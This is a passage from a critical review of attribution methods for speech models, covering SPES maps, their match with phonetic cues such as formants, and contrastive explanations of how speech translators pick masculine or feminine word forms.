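| German, deletion | 2.34 | 8.79 | 10.85 |
| Spanish, deletion | 2.45 | 9.03 | 13.01 |
| Recognition, size | 29.71 | 47.85 | 36.92 |
| German, size | 29.28 | 48.53 | 43.89 |
| Spanish, size | 29.47 | 46.00 | 43.04 |

SPES has the best score in every row by a wide margin, and its recognition score is close to the maximum. The curve starts at the model's ordinary WER of 10.8, so even if removing the top 5% of a map's cells made the model get every word wrong, the map would score only about 97.8.

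SPES leads bubble noise partly because it uses more maskings. In an appendix that gives both methods 1,000 maskings, SPES scores 75.22 for recognition, its lead shrinks from 27.5 points to 10.2, and its map is slightly less compact than that of bubble noise (39.54 against 36.92). With much larger patches, 20 to 60 per second, SPES scores 79.71 and its map size falls to 26.91. SPES is still the better choice for a fixed amount of computing time, because each masking takes much less of it. But the choice of areas to hide explains less of the lead than the main table suggests.

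### Which parts of the method matter

Fucci and colleagues then changed one part of SPES at a time:

| Version | Recognition: deletion | German: deletion | Spanish: deletion | Recognition: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SPES | 92.54 | 2.34 | 2.45 | 29.71 |
| One scale instead of three | 92.22 | 2.49 | 2.56 | 29.94 |
| Same number of patches for any duration | 92.37 | 2.35 | 2.46 | 30.45 |
| Regular grid instead of clusters | 90.73 | 2.84 | 2.93 | 33.31 |
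| Probability of one token instead of divergence | 87.44 | 4.76 | 4.99 | 29.85 |

Replacing the divergence worsened the deletion scores the most, roughly doubling those for translation. Fucci and colleagues reasonably conclude that the divergence is particularly important, but it may be important for a different reason than the one they give.

When a model is confident of a token, the divergence gives nearly all its weight to that token, and r is close to the drop in the token's log-probability. If one masking lowers the probability of "step" from 0.90 to 0.05 and another lowers it from 0.90 to 0.005, the plain differences are almost the same, 0.85 and 0.895, but the drops in log-probability differ by 2.3. Such low probabilities may be common, since SPES hides half the spectrogram each time. The benefit could then come mostly from the logarithm and only a little from the other 7,999 tokens.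 Testing the drop in log-probability as a third option would separate these two effects.

When a regular grid replaces the clusters, SPES still scores 90.73 for recognition, 19 points more than the method that hides single cells. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from hiding neighbouring cells together, and following the shapes in the sound adds less than two points. Clusters make the maps somewhat more faithful and clearly more compact (the grid increases their size by 12% to 13%). Fucci and colleagues describe attention to these shapes as crucial for isolating the patterns that models use, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

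The other two changes affect deletion very little. A different draw of random maskings alone might produce differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points.

### What the comparison leaves out

Both competing methods work by perturbation. Fucci and colleagues did not test gradients, integrated gradients or LRP, which all need much less computation. They object that gradients can be unstable and that the results of decomposition depend on the choice of rules. Both objections are reasonable, and Shen and colleagues found standard methods generally unreliable for speech classification. But integrated gradients was usually the most consistent of the methods Shen and colleagues tried, so it would have been a natural method to compare with SPES. Ranjan and colleagues later included integrated gradients in their comparison on Whisper and Canary-Qwen but left out SPES. Neither study shows whether SPES is more faithful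 than a good gradient method on the same model.

The main results and the appendices also lack a random ranking for comparison. This matters more than usual because the maps differ in how clustered their scores are, as well as in accuracy. SPES gives neighbouring cells similar scores, so deletion by a SPES map removes whole chunks of sound. Single-cell masking produces speckled maps, so deletion removes scattered cells, which a model can largely fill in from their neighbours. Fucci and colleagues note that the model works well when single cells are missing. Some of the 21-point gap may therefore arise because removing chunks does more damage, wherever they are.

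A good control would give random scores to the same SLIC patches and run the deletion test on those. A ranking by loudness, similar to the baseline Trinh and Mandel used for bubble noise, would be just as easy to add. I expect SPES would beat both, since its test scores are near the maximum, but the margin would show how much it reveals about the model.

 

Fucci and colleagues also left out the large public models and trained their own, with 113 million parameters each. Whisper translates only into English, so it could not be used for German and Spanish. Their models also beat Meta's SeamlessM4T on all three tasks, with a WER of 10.8 against 15.8, and BLEU scores of 30.7 against 23.0 for German and 34.9 against 31.8 for Spanish. Running a small model thousands of times also takes less compute. Only this last reason applies to Whisper as an English recogniser, and Whisper comes in small versions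 too. Testing Whisper would have been useful, because a model with different training may react differently to blanked patches.

Papi and colleagues, including Fucci, later ran SPES on models with 474 and 878 million parameters that transcribe and translate English and Italian. On speeches from the European Parliament, the deletion scores were 92.6 and 90.8 for English recognition and between 2.3 and 2.7 for translation, so SPES does not depend on the models being small. Both models scored 97.0 for Italian recognition, but their WER was about 22%, twice as high as for English. The Italian score may be higher simply because a weaker recogniser breaks down sooner when sound is missing. These models have the same kind of encoder as the earlier ones, so the results provide little evidence about other designs.

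### The price of a map

Papi and colleagues' test sets contained about three hours of English and six hours of Italian speech. On a single NVIDIA A40 graphics processor, SPES took about 27 hours to explain the output of a 125-million-parameter English recogniser, three to four days for the 474-million-parameter model and six to eight days for the largest, depending on the language. Transcribing or translating the same recordings took 2.5 to 6.5 minutes. For the smallest model, explaining the output took about 650 times as long as producing it.

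Long recordings account for most of the processing time, because that time grows with the square of a recording's duration. A thirty-second recording takes roughly nine times as long to process as a ten-second one.

These maps take too long to compute for live captions or large archives, but an auditor could still use one to check a single disputed sentence. The English test set had 1,130 segments, so 27 hours comes to about a minute and a half per segment. Using only 1,000 maskings with large patches would be faster. In Fucci and colleagues' tests, that version scored 79.71 for English recognition, while single-cell masking scored 71.39 with 20,000 maskings.

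## Do the explanations pick out the cues that phonetics predicts?

Phoneticians have spent decades working out which parts of a sound people use to tell "s" from "f" or "t" from "k". If a recogniser has learned to use the same parts, an accurate attribution map should highlight them. Fucci and colleagues compared maps with these known cues in a few cases when they introduced SPES, and later did a larger study.

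### Vowels, fricatives and plosives

In a vowel, the vocal folds produce a buzz with many frequencies, and the throat and mouth strengthen some of them. Phoneticians call the strengthened bands formants and number them from the lowest frequency up, as F1, F2 and so on. F1 rises as the tongue moves down, and F2 rises as it moves forward, so these two largely determine which vowel a listener hears. In *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2020) averaged many recordings of each speech sound. The vowels of "father" and "cat" both had a formant at about 700 hertz, but the next one was at about 1,200 hertz in "father" and about 1,900 in "cat".

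In a fricative, air hisses through a narrow gap. Sibilant fricatives have strong noise in a limited range, above about 4,000 hertz for "s" and "z" and between 2,000 and 4,000 hertz for "sh" and the middle consonant of "measure". The noise of "f", "v" and the "th" sounds of "thin" and "this" is weaker and spreads over many frequencies.

For a plosive such as "t", the speaker closes the mouth completely and then releases the air. The closure is often silent, and the release begins with a short burst of noise. The burst's frequencies are low if the lips made the closure ("p", "b"), high if the tip of the tongue did ("t", "d"), and in between if the back of the tongue did ("k", "g"). The formants of a neighbouring vowel also shift as the mouth moves towards or away from the closure. A map for "t" that highlights part of the vowel may therefore be right.

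### "So" and "no"

In the SPES paper, Fucci and colleagues first checked timing. They averaged the maps of the tokens in each word, took the highest score in each frame, and compared the result with word timings from Gentle, a forced aligner. The average score was significantly higher inside the word's time span than outside it (t-test, p < 0.01), but with so many frames, even a very small difference would be significant.

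For frequency, they compared 143 occurrences of "so" with 46 of "no". The two words share a vowel, so their maps should match on the vowel and differ on the consonant. Both had peaks around 500 and 1,200 hertz, as expected for the vowel. "So" also had high scores above 4,000 hertz, where the noise of "s" lies, while "no" had a peak near 300 hertz, where "n" has a low murmur. The high scores for "so" were at slightly higher frequencies for women than for men, which fits women's shorter vocal tracts.

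All of this is what one would hope to see, but it covers only two words.

### Twenty-five speech sounds

In *Echoes of Phonetics*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 11 vowels, 8 fricatives and 6 plosives. They trained an English recogniser of the same design and size as before on four public speech collections, and tested it on part of TIMIT, the hand-annotated collection that Wu used. This part has 450 sentences, each read by seven speakers. The recogniser's WER was 6.69%, and they kept only the 2,191 of 3,150 recordings that it transcribed without error. This avoids mismatches between transcript and annotation, but it means the comparison doesn't cover recordings with errors.

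They made a SPES map for each word, taking the highest score for each cell if the word had several tokens, and kept only the top 3% of cells. They chose 3% by looking at maps and judging which cut-off best captured the salient features, so human expectations influenced the result before the comparison began. The cut-off also hides how scattered the rest of the map is. Ranjan and colleagues say that spectrogram maps of this kind are often diffuse and hard to interpret for single words.

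Fucci and colleagues computed two measures from the remaining cells:

- Time coverage is the share of a sound's frames that contain at least one kept cell.
- Spectral match is the share of occurrences in which a kept cell lies at the expected frequency. For vowels, they measured F1 to F4 at the midpoint. For fricatives they used the loudest frequency bin at the midpoint, and for plosives the loudest bin at the start of the release.

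Time coverage was close to 100% for vowels. It was above the whole-word average for sibilants and below it for the other fricatives, except for the "th" of "this". Median coverage was 100% for plosive releases and lower for closures.

The spectral match varied much more. The table gives the averages for vowels and a selection of the consonants:

| Cue | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Vowels, F1 | 71.4% | 64.8% |
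| Vowels, F2 | 76.5% | 72.4% |
| Vowels, F3 | 46.5% | 47.2% |
| Vowels, F4 | 28.9% | 29.1% |
| "sh", loudest bin | 76.4% | 75.1% |
| "s", loudest bin | 48.5% | 54.5% |
| "th" of "thin", loudest bin | 23.4% | 17.6% |
| "f", loudest bin | 20.3% | 8.4% |
| "t", loudest bin | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| "k", loudest bin | 70.0% | 72.8% |
| "b", loudest bin | 47.6% | 48.5% |
| "p", loudest bin | 22.1% | 22.0% |

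(The paper prints 73.7% for men's F2, but its figures for the individual vowels average 76.5%.)

These percentages are hard to judge without a chance level, which Fucci and colleagues do not give. A three-second recording has 300 frames of 80 bins, or 24,000 cells, and 3% of that is 720. A word lasting 0.3 seconds covers 2,400 cells. If all 720 fell inside the word, they would fill 30% of it, and a random arrangement would hit any given formant about 30% of the time. By this rough estimate, the match for F1 and F2 is more than twice chance, the match for F4 is no better than chance, and the match for "f" may be below it. The same estimate gives 24 kept cells per frame, so time coverage near 100% is not very impressive, although the differences between sounds are still informative.

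Vowels with a low tongue position matched best. For men, the vowel of "cat" reached 96.5% for F1 and 97.1% for F2, compared with 42.7% and 61.1% for the vowel of "see". Fucci and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that when F1 is very low, the highest scores may shift down towards the pitch of the voice.

Women's F1 matched less often than men's for every vowel, and their F2 matched less often for nine of the eleven. Fucci and colleagues conclude that the model captures the patterns in men's vowels better, and they propose checking whether accuracy differs too. But women's "s", "t" and "k" matched more often than men's, so the model does not seem to handle women's speech worse in general. Measurement error may also contribute to the gap in vowels. Formants are harder to locate in high voices because the harmonics are further apart, and a wrongly measured formant would count as a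 mismatch even if the map highlighted the-true one.

Fucci and colleagues suggest that the model lacks a clear cue for "f" and "th" and compensates in some other way. A simpler explanation is that these sounds have a nearly flat spectrum, so their loudest frequency bin is largely accidental and there is no reason for any recogniser to depend on it.

### When a match counts as evidence

Agreement with phonetics makes an explanation plausible. Whether it also supports faithfulness depends on how likely an unfaithful method would be to agree as well:

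odds of faithfulness after a match = odds before × P(match | faithful) / P(match | unfaithful)

A match with phonetics is weak evidence that an explanation method is faithful if an unfaithful method would often match too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful, and that a faithful one would match 90% of the time. If an unfaithful one would match 10% of the time, a match raises the probability of faithfulness from 50% to 90%. If it would match 80% of the time, the probability rises only to 53%. A faithful method might also match less than 90% of the time, because a recogniser may have learned cues that people do not use.

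An unfaithful method would probably often match the phonetic predictions, because phonetic cues tend to be loud. Formants are peaks of energy by definition. For fricatives and plosives, the measure is only whether the map includes the loudest bin. Most of the other results also follow loudness. Vowels are generally louder than consonants, sibilants are louder than "f" and "th", and a burst is louder than the closure before it. F1 and F2 usually have more energy than F3 and F4, and the vowel of "cat" has more than the vowel of "see". A program that marked the loudest cells of each word could probably reproduce much of the table without running the recogniser.

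SPES gives a patch a high score only if hiding it changes the recogniser's prediction, so a loud patch that the model doesn't use should score low. But SPES hides a patch by setting it to the recording's average energy, which changes a very loud patch a lot and an average one hardly at all. It also groups cells of similar energy into patches, so the patches already have the outlines of formants before the model is run. If the model uses only part of a patch, the whole patch still gets the score.

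Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney (2026), in *Gradient-Based Speech-to-Text Alignment for Any ASR Model*, show that using loudness can improve agreement with annotators. They used gradients to find when each word occurs, and got usable timings from all sixteen recognisers they tried. But the gradients also responded to silent frames, so the researchers gave louder frames more weight. On spontaneous speech, with one choice of settings, this cut the average error in Whisper's word boundaries from 70 to 53 milliseconds. The weighting is a sensible way to get better timings, but it doesn't make the gradients a better explanation of Whisper, because the loudness comes from the recording and not from the model.

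Some results suggest that maps of recognisers show more than loudness. At the release of "p", the kept cells in SPES maps lay mostly below 1,000 hertz, as phonetics predicts for a lip closure, but they included the loudest bin only 22% of the time. Plosive closures have far less energy than average, so filling them in alters the recording considerably. They still had lower coverage than releases, so the size of the alteration alone cannot explain the scores. Using bubble noise, Trinh and Mandel found that a recogniser could identify "actually" from an area between 400 and 3,200 hertz where the clean recording had little energy. Fucci and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which a neural recogniser relied on high-energy regions and an older statistical one did not. The two recognisers' maps should have looked alike if they had reflected only the sound.

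Methods that don't group cells by energy have found similar cues. Krug and Stober used gradients to mask out the parts of their averages that mattered little for the prediction, which left the two vowel formants and, for "t", a sudden drop in energy. The result is still an average of recordings, so it shares the weakness of their earlier pictures. *How Does a Deep Neural Network Look at Lexical Stress in English Words?* (Allouche, Asael and colleagues, 2025) applied LRP to classifiers that decide which syllable of a word is stressed, as in "PROtest" and "proTEST". The best classifier depended strongly on F1 and F2 of the stressed vowel. This somewhat supports the idea that networks learn to use formants, but a stress classifier does not transcribe speech, and LRP tends to give larger scores to larger inputs.

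### Controls that could separate loudness from reliance

The simplest control is a map based only on loudness. For each word, a program would select the loudest cells, as many as the SPES map keeps inside the word, and compute the same spectral match. If the loudness map also reached about 70% for F1 and F2, the match would be no evidence that SPES describes the recogniser. Trinh and Mandel's loudness baseline for bubble noise does not settle this, because they scored the maps by adding noise rather than by their match with phonetics. Neither the SPES paper nor *Echoes of Phonetics* reports a loudness map, and Ranjan and colleagues did not include one in their comparison. Repeating the phonetic comparison with the regular-grid version of SPES would also show how much of the match comes from the shape of the patches.

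Another control replaces the trained model with an untrained one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this for image classifiers by replacing the learned weights with random ones. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, so they could not have been showing what the classifier had learned. Maps from integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The paper also showed that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces maps that look much like those of some popular methods. For spectrograms, maps could follow loudness in the same way that these image maps follow edges.

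The same test would be easy to run with SPES, which needs only the model's predictions. One could give an untrained recogniser the same recordings and earlier tokens, then check whether F1 and F2 still fall within the top 3%. *Echoes of Phonetics* does not include this test either. The test is feasible for sound, since *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) applied it to ten untrained music classifiers.

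Passing both tests would show that the maps depend on training and reflect more than loudness, but not that they identify the right cue. Testing that requires a recogniser whose cues are known, like the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to recognise wolves by the snow. One could train a recogniser on recordings in which everything above 4,000 hertz comes from a different, randomly chosen recording. The high frequencies would be as loud as before but would carry no information about the words, so the recogniser should learn to ignore them. A faithful map for "s" should then be dark above 4,000 hertz, even if an "s" in the test recording is loudest there and phonetics predicts a bright patch.

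## Why did the model choose this word and not another?

Even a faithful map may be too broad for an auditor's question. Suppose an English speaker says "I have become a student" and a model translates the sentence into Italian. The model has to translate "become" as "diventata" if the speaker is a woman and "diventato" if the speaker is a man, but the English words don't indicate the speaker's gender. If the model writes "diventato" for a woman, the auditor wants to know why the word ends in "o" rather than "a".

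An ordinary attribution map for "diventato" shows everything that contributed to the word. Most of that is probably the sound of "become", which the model uses for either ending. Whatever determined the ending, perhaps something in the speaker's voice, may show only faintly on the same map, and the auditor can't separate it from the rest.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) shows that the same problem arises in text. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary explanations often give the highest score to "from", which calls for a verb in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model preferred "barking" to "crying", the word "dog" stood out, and when they asked why it preferred "barking" to "walking", "stop" stood out.

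Researchers call an answer to this question a contrastive explanation. The word the model wrote is the target, and the alternative is the foil. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, point out that people tend to hear any explanation as an answer to "why this rather than that?", even if nobody has named the alternative. Two readers with different alternatives in mind can therefore interpret the same attribution map differently.

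Conti and colleagues brought contrastive explanations to speech-to-text models in 2025. They kept the random masking of SPES but changed the unit it explains and the score it gives each masking.

### Probabilities for whole words

SPES explains individual tokens, but "diventata" and "diventato" are whole words, which may have different numbers of tokens. In one of Conti and colleagues' examples, the speaker says "I was the classic Asian student" and the model translates "student" as "studentessa". This feminine form is made of two tokens, "studente" and "ssa", while the masculine form is only the first token.

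The usual way to get a word's probability is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens. Here that gives 0.899 for "studentessa", the word the model wrote, and 0.908 for the masculine "studente", so the masculine looks slightly more likely. But 0.908 is the probability that the word begins with "studente", which includes the cases in which "ssa" follows. This overlap is why the two numbers add up to far more than 1, which would be impossible if they were the probabilities of two alternative words.

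Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, give the correction for models whose tokens mark where a word begins. Such a model shows that one word is over only by starting the next, so the formula has to include that step:

p(word) = p(token 1) × … × p(token n) × P(a new word starts next) / P(a new word starts here)

The denominator is the probability that the previous word had ended. After "studente", the model gives "ssa" a probability of 0.899 / 0.908, or 99%, which leaves at most 1% for the start of a new word. The corrected probability of the masculine form is 0.004.

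In practice the correction made little difference. Conti and colleagues found fewer than ten examples in which plain multiplication ranked the foil above the word the model wrote, and the two calculations gave similar flip rates. The correction would probably matter more for a recogniser choosing between "step" and "steps", where one word is the beginning of the other.

### Three ways to score a masking

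Let p be a word's probability with the whole recording and p̃ its probability after a masking, with t for the target and f for the foil. Conti and colleagues compared three scores:

base = p(t) − p̃(t)

difference = [p(t) − p̃(t)] − [p(f) − p̃(f)]

relative = p(t) / [p(t) + p(f)] − p̃(t) / [p̃(t) + p̃(f)]

The base score does not depend on the foil. The difference score comes from Yin and Neubig and is common in work on text. Jacovi and colleagues introduced the relative score to measure how removing part of a text changes a classifier's preference between two labels. Here, the relative score depends only on the relative probabilities of the chosen word and the foil.

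An invented example shows how far apart the scores can be:

| Hidden sound | "diventata" (target) | "diventato" (foil) | Base | Difference | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.01 | | | |
| Part of "become" | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "I" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.32 |

Hiding part of "become" makes both forms ten times less likely, but the feminine is still 90 times as likely as the masculine. The hidden sound has nothing to do with gender, yet the base and difference scores both rank it first. Subtracting the change in the masculine foil hardly affects the difference score because the foil was so unlikely to begin with. Conti and colleagues chose the relative score because it gives the sound zero and ranks "I" first.

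The problem is the use of raw probabilities more than the subtraction. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which uses LRP to trace errors of large language models, subtracts logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. The difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it stays the same when both words become ten times less likely. Conti and colleagues did not compare the relative score with a logarithmic one, which might have worked as well.

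The relative score also has a weakness, because it can be high even when a masking makes both words very unlikely. If a masking lowers the probability of "diventata" to 0.00001 and that of "diventato" to 0.00003, the score is 0.989 − 0.25, or 0.74. That is more than twice the score for "I", although the model would now write neither word. Such cases may be common with so much of the spectrogram hidden. Averaging over many maskings reduces their effect, but they could still add noise to the map.

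### Hiding the highlighted sound

Conti and colleagues tested their maps on MuST-SHE, a set of excerpts from TED talks. Its annotators marked words that are neutral in English but gendered in Spanish, French or Italian, and recorded both the correct form and the wrong one. The researchers used only words that refer to the speaker and where the model had written one of the two forms. The main model was a Transformer with 72 million parameters that translates English into eight languages.

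They hid the highest-scored cells step by step and measured coverage (how often the model still wrote either form) and the flip rate (how often, in those cases, it switched to the other form). For French, hiding just the 2% of cells scored highest by the difference maps pushed coverage below 20%, so those cells evidently carried the word itself. With the relative maps, coverage stayed above 30% even after 20% of the cells were hidden. The difference maps were also nearly the same as ordinary ones, with a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.33 for the relative maps. The low correlation alone proves little, because a random map would not resemble the ordinary one either.

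When Conti and colleagues hid the 5% of the input that the relative maps ranked highest, more than 70% of the feminine French words still in coverage became masculine, as did more than 60% in Spanish and Italian. The flip rate for masculine words was lower, levelling off at about 30% in French and not going much above 40% in Spanish and Italian.

The gap was smaller for Conformers, models whose encoders add convolutional layers to the Transformer design. With 10% of the cells hidden, the flip rates for both genders were between 30% and 60%. A larger Conformer with more training data had similar results for Spanish, with flip rates of around 50% for feminine words and a little over 40% for masculine ones.

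Conti and colleagues suspected that masculine words flipped less often because the Transformer writes the masculine by default.

### How often each form occurs in the training data

The same six researchers examined this default in their follow-up, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*. They chose the Transformer and three smaller Conformers, one for each target language, because all four had learned only from MuST-C, whose text anyone can search. These models are not the best available, and the Conformers translate better than the Transformer overall. But the Transformer is much better at matching the speaker's gender:

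| | Transformer | Conformers |
|---|---|---|
| Terms per language | 355 to 440 | 309 to 453 |
| Correct gender, feminine terms | 77% to 81% | 39% to 50% |
| Correct gender, masculine terms | 91% to 94% | 73% to 77% |

(For French, the Transformer has 355 terms here and 975 in the first study, although both papers describe the same selection.)

For the terms in the study, masculine forms made up an average of 68% to 72% of the occurrences in the training data. When the Transformer wrote a feminine form, that form was the rarer of the two in 86% to 92% of cases, so a preference for the form it saw more often does not fully explain its gender bias.

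Across the three languages, the masculine form was more common in training in 1,043 cases, and the Transformer wrote the feminine in 42% of them. In the 109 cases where the feminine was more common, it wrote the feminine in 53%. Which form of a particular word was more common in training therefore made only a small difference.

The measure is crude because it counts every occurrence of a word form. It counts "curiosa" as feminine whether the word describes a woman or agrees with a feminine noun such as "storia" ("story"). Counting only the cases where speakers describe themselves might predict the model's choices better.

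### What the decoder expects without sound

A decoder that learns to continue sentences picks up general expectations about the language, including which gender is usual. Researchers call these expectations the internal language model. To estimate it for the four models, the researchers replaced the encoder's output with zeros, kept the words already written, and measured the probabilities of the masculine and feminine forms. They report the masculine form's share, p(masculine) / [p(masculine) + p(feminine)].

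This share averaged 0.76 in Spanish, 0.81 in French and 0.73 in Italian for the Transformer, and 0.63 or 0.64 for the Conformers. Without sound, all the models favour the masculine, and the Transformer's masculine bias is stronger than that of its training data.

The share was lower when the full model wrote a feminine form (0.58 to 0.71 for the Transformer) than when it wrote a masculine one (0.85 to 0.88). Although the zeros contain no voice, the earlier words can reveal the gender. In "la classica studentessa", the first two words are already feminine, so the decoder can get the third right without any audio.

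The recording can strongly counter these expectations, as it does for "diventata" in one example. The masculine form accounts for 57% of the training occurrences and has a share of 0.85 without sound. With the recording, the Transformer gives the feminine form a share of 0.99, up from 0.15 without sound.

Such reversals were common in the Transformer. In 74% of the cases in which it wrote a feminine form, its internal language model had rated the masculine as more likely, compared with 51% for the Conformers. The Conformers' output also followed their internal language models more closely. The correlations between the masculine shares with and without sound were 0.62 to 0.65 for the Conformers and 0.38 to 0.47 for the Transformer. The Transformer had the stronger masculine bias in its decoder but made fewer mistakes with women, apparently because it made more use of the recording.

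The exact shares depend on how well zeros stand in for missing sound. *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022) gives the usual justification for zeros, which is that a normalisation layer keeps the encoder's output centred on zero, so zeros resemble an average recording. But zeros did worse than two alternatives when Zeineldeen, Glushko and colleagues (2021) tested them on telephone conversations in *Investigating Methods to Improve Language Model Integration for Attention-based Encoder-Decoder ASR Models*. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, was 114 with zeros, 65 with the average encoder output and 26 with a small network trained for the purpose. The follow-up nevertheless cites this paper for the claim that zeros do as well as more complex methods. The masculine bias would probably survive a better estimate, but its size might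 change.

An earlier experiment supports the idea that the internal language model affects gender. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation*, estimated it from the average encoder output, partly subtracted it, and added an external language model trained on text by speakers of the desired gender:

score = log p(full model) − β₁ log p(internal) + β₂ log p(external)

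where β₁ and β₂ are adjustable weights. For Spanish, the accuracy on feminine words rose from 45.7% to 76.7%. Accuracy was always better with the subtraction than with the external model alone, so the decoder's own expectations do seem to have been holding it back.

Comparing the model with and without sound does not show that it uses the speaker's voice, because a recording also contains words, and their topic may suggest a gender. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of voice and topic by having male and female synthetic voices read the same passages on stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral topics. They asked five speech-to-speech models to name the speaker's gender. OpenAI's gpt-audio was wrong 2% of the time when voice and topic agreed and 90% of the time when they conflicted. In the pooled results for all three languages, a more feminine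 topic made every model more likely to answer "female".

Naming a gender is a different task from translating, and one of the five models, Kimi-Audio, always followed the voice in English and Spanish when the topic clashed with it. Still, the same design would suit translation. If the model writes "diventata" for a sentence in a woman's voice and "diventato" for the same sentence in a man's, the voice caused the change.

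### First-person pronouns and formants

To find the most important words in the contrastive maps, the researchers located each English word with a forced aligner and gave it the highest score within its time span. In the Transformer's maps, "I" most often ranked first. Among examples in which hiding the highlighted cells changed the gender, "I" was the top word in 38% for Spanish, 36% for French and 46% for Italian. Among the remaining examples, the shares were 17%, 22% and 26%, calculated from the published totals.

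When related words such as "my", "me" and "myself" are included, the share in the flipped examples rises to between 43% and 54%, but for the Conformers it is only 15% to 20%. The researchers compare this to how a text translation model uses "she" to decide the gender of a later word. "I" is gender-neutral in writing, but in speech it carries the speaker's voice, and a model that connects "become" with "I" could take the gender from there.

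This idea fits the Transformer's higher accuracy, but the Transformer and the Conformers also differ in their encoders and in the number of languages they translate into, which could also explain the gap. The high scores of "I" may have another cause too. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the speaker's gender from the encoder's output. In the same Transformer, they found the gender information mostly near the beginning of the sequence. English sentences about oneself often begin with "I", so the map may highlight the position rather than the pronoun. Comparing sentences that start with "I" with sentences in which it comes later would help to separate the two explanations.

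The follow-up found the highest average scores between 350 and 2,500 hertz, where the first two formants lie, and lower scores between 80 and 350 hertz, the range of the voice's fundamental frequency, or pitch. Many researchers had assumed that translation models judge gender by pitch. The scores peaked at about 500 to 900 and 1,200 to 1,600 hertz for masculine words, and higher, at about 800 to 1,100 and 1,400 to 1,800 hertz, for feminine words, as expected from women's shorter vocal tracts.

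The contrastive score makes this better evidence than an ordinary map. If a formant only helped the model recognise "become", hiding it would lower the probability of both Italian forms alike, and the score would be near zero. But the model could still be using pitch. The vocal folds produce energy at every multiple of the fundamental frequency, so a network could extract the pitch from the spacing of the harmonics at higher frequencies. Shifting pitch and formants separately with software could show which of them changes "diventata" to "diventato".

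The researchers acknowledge that pitch may play a part, and note that in 99.9% of the Transformer's flipped examples, the hidden cells included at least one in the pitch range. This is very weak evidence, because the range takes up roughly a tenth of the spectrogram's bins and even the top 1% of a ten-second recording is 800 cells, so nearly any selection would include at least one cell in it.

Newer systems may not work this way. Many combine a speech encoder with a text translator through an adapter, a small network that converts the output of one into input for the other. Fucci and colleagues' probes recovered gender from the older Transformer with an average score of 95 out of 100 (macro F1) on sentences about the speaker. Probes applied after the adapters in two newer systems, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, scored 54 and 61. SeamlessM4T got only 14% of feminine words right. If the voice's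 gender hardly reaches the decoder, there is little for a contrastive map to show.

### What the flipped examples establish

The findings about "I" and the formants depend on a causal check in which the researchers hid up to 20% of the highest-scored cells. This changed the gender in 37% to 47% of examples, or 132 to 186 per language and model, and the researchers drew their main conclusions from those examples.

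The check is a strength of the study. In each of these recordings, hiding the cells switched the gender the model wrote, while the rest of the input stayed the same. A probe can't show that information affects the output, since a model may contain information it never uses.

But the check tests all the hidden cells together. A fifth of a ten-second spectrogram is 16,000 cells, and any of them may have caused the flip. The check therefore doesn't show that "I" made the difference, even though it had the highest score.

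Many of the flips also went in the direction one would expect from almost any damage to the recording. With no sound, the Transformer tends to choose masculine forms, so hiding enough of a woman's voice should turn "diventata" into "diventato" even if the map is poor. The Transformer flipped on 52% to 67% of feminine examples, but only 19% to 25% of masculine ones. The masculine flips are more convincing evidence because they go against this tendency. The Conformers flipped on more of the masculine examples, 34% to 41%.

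The other 53% to 63% of examples are hard to interpret. The map may have marked the wrong cells, or it may have marked the right ones while the voice was still audible in the remaining four fifths of the recording. Some masculine forms may have been defaults that didn't depend on the sound. The gender may also have come from an earlier word. SPES keeps the earlier words fixed while it makes a map, so once "la" is there, the map for "studentessa" may show little of the voice that led to "la". Or the model may have stopped writing either form. Without knowing how often each happened, one can't assume that the model handled these examples the same way as the flipped ones.

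Neither study reports a control with random masks, which would show how much the maps add. At each step, the researchers would hide the same number of cells in randomly chosen patches, repeat this with many random draws, and count the flips separately for each gender. Masks based on the Transformer's maps changed the gender in 41% of the Spanish examples. If random masks changed it in 15% (an invented figure), more than a third of the analysed flips might have happened whatever the researchers had hidden. If random masks changed it in only 2%, nearly all the flips would be due to the maps.

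In studies of images, attribution maps beat random baselines in some cases but not in others. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared maps with random orderings in a deletion test where lower scores are better. Grad-CAM, a gradient method, scored 0.544 on one network, worse than the 0.508 for random orderings. Attention rollout, which uses a model's attention weights, scored 0.221 on another network, far better than the 0.480 for random orderings. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), most methods did no better than a random mask on deletion.

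For speech, the random patches should be as loud and as tightly clustered in time as the highlighted ones. They should also be replaced with the same fill value, which *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found strongly affects deletion results for images.

The claim about pronouns needs a narrower test. One could hide only "I", and in a separate run hide another word of similar length, loudness and position. If hiding "I" changed "diventata" to "diventato" much more often than hiding the other word did, the model would be getting the speaker's gender from the pronoun.

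## Can attention weights serve as explanations?

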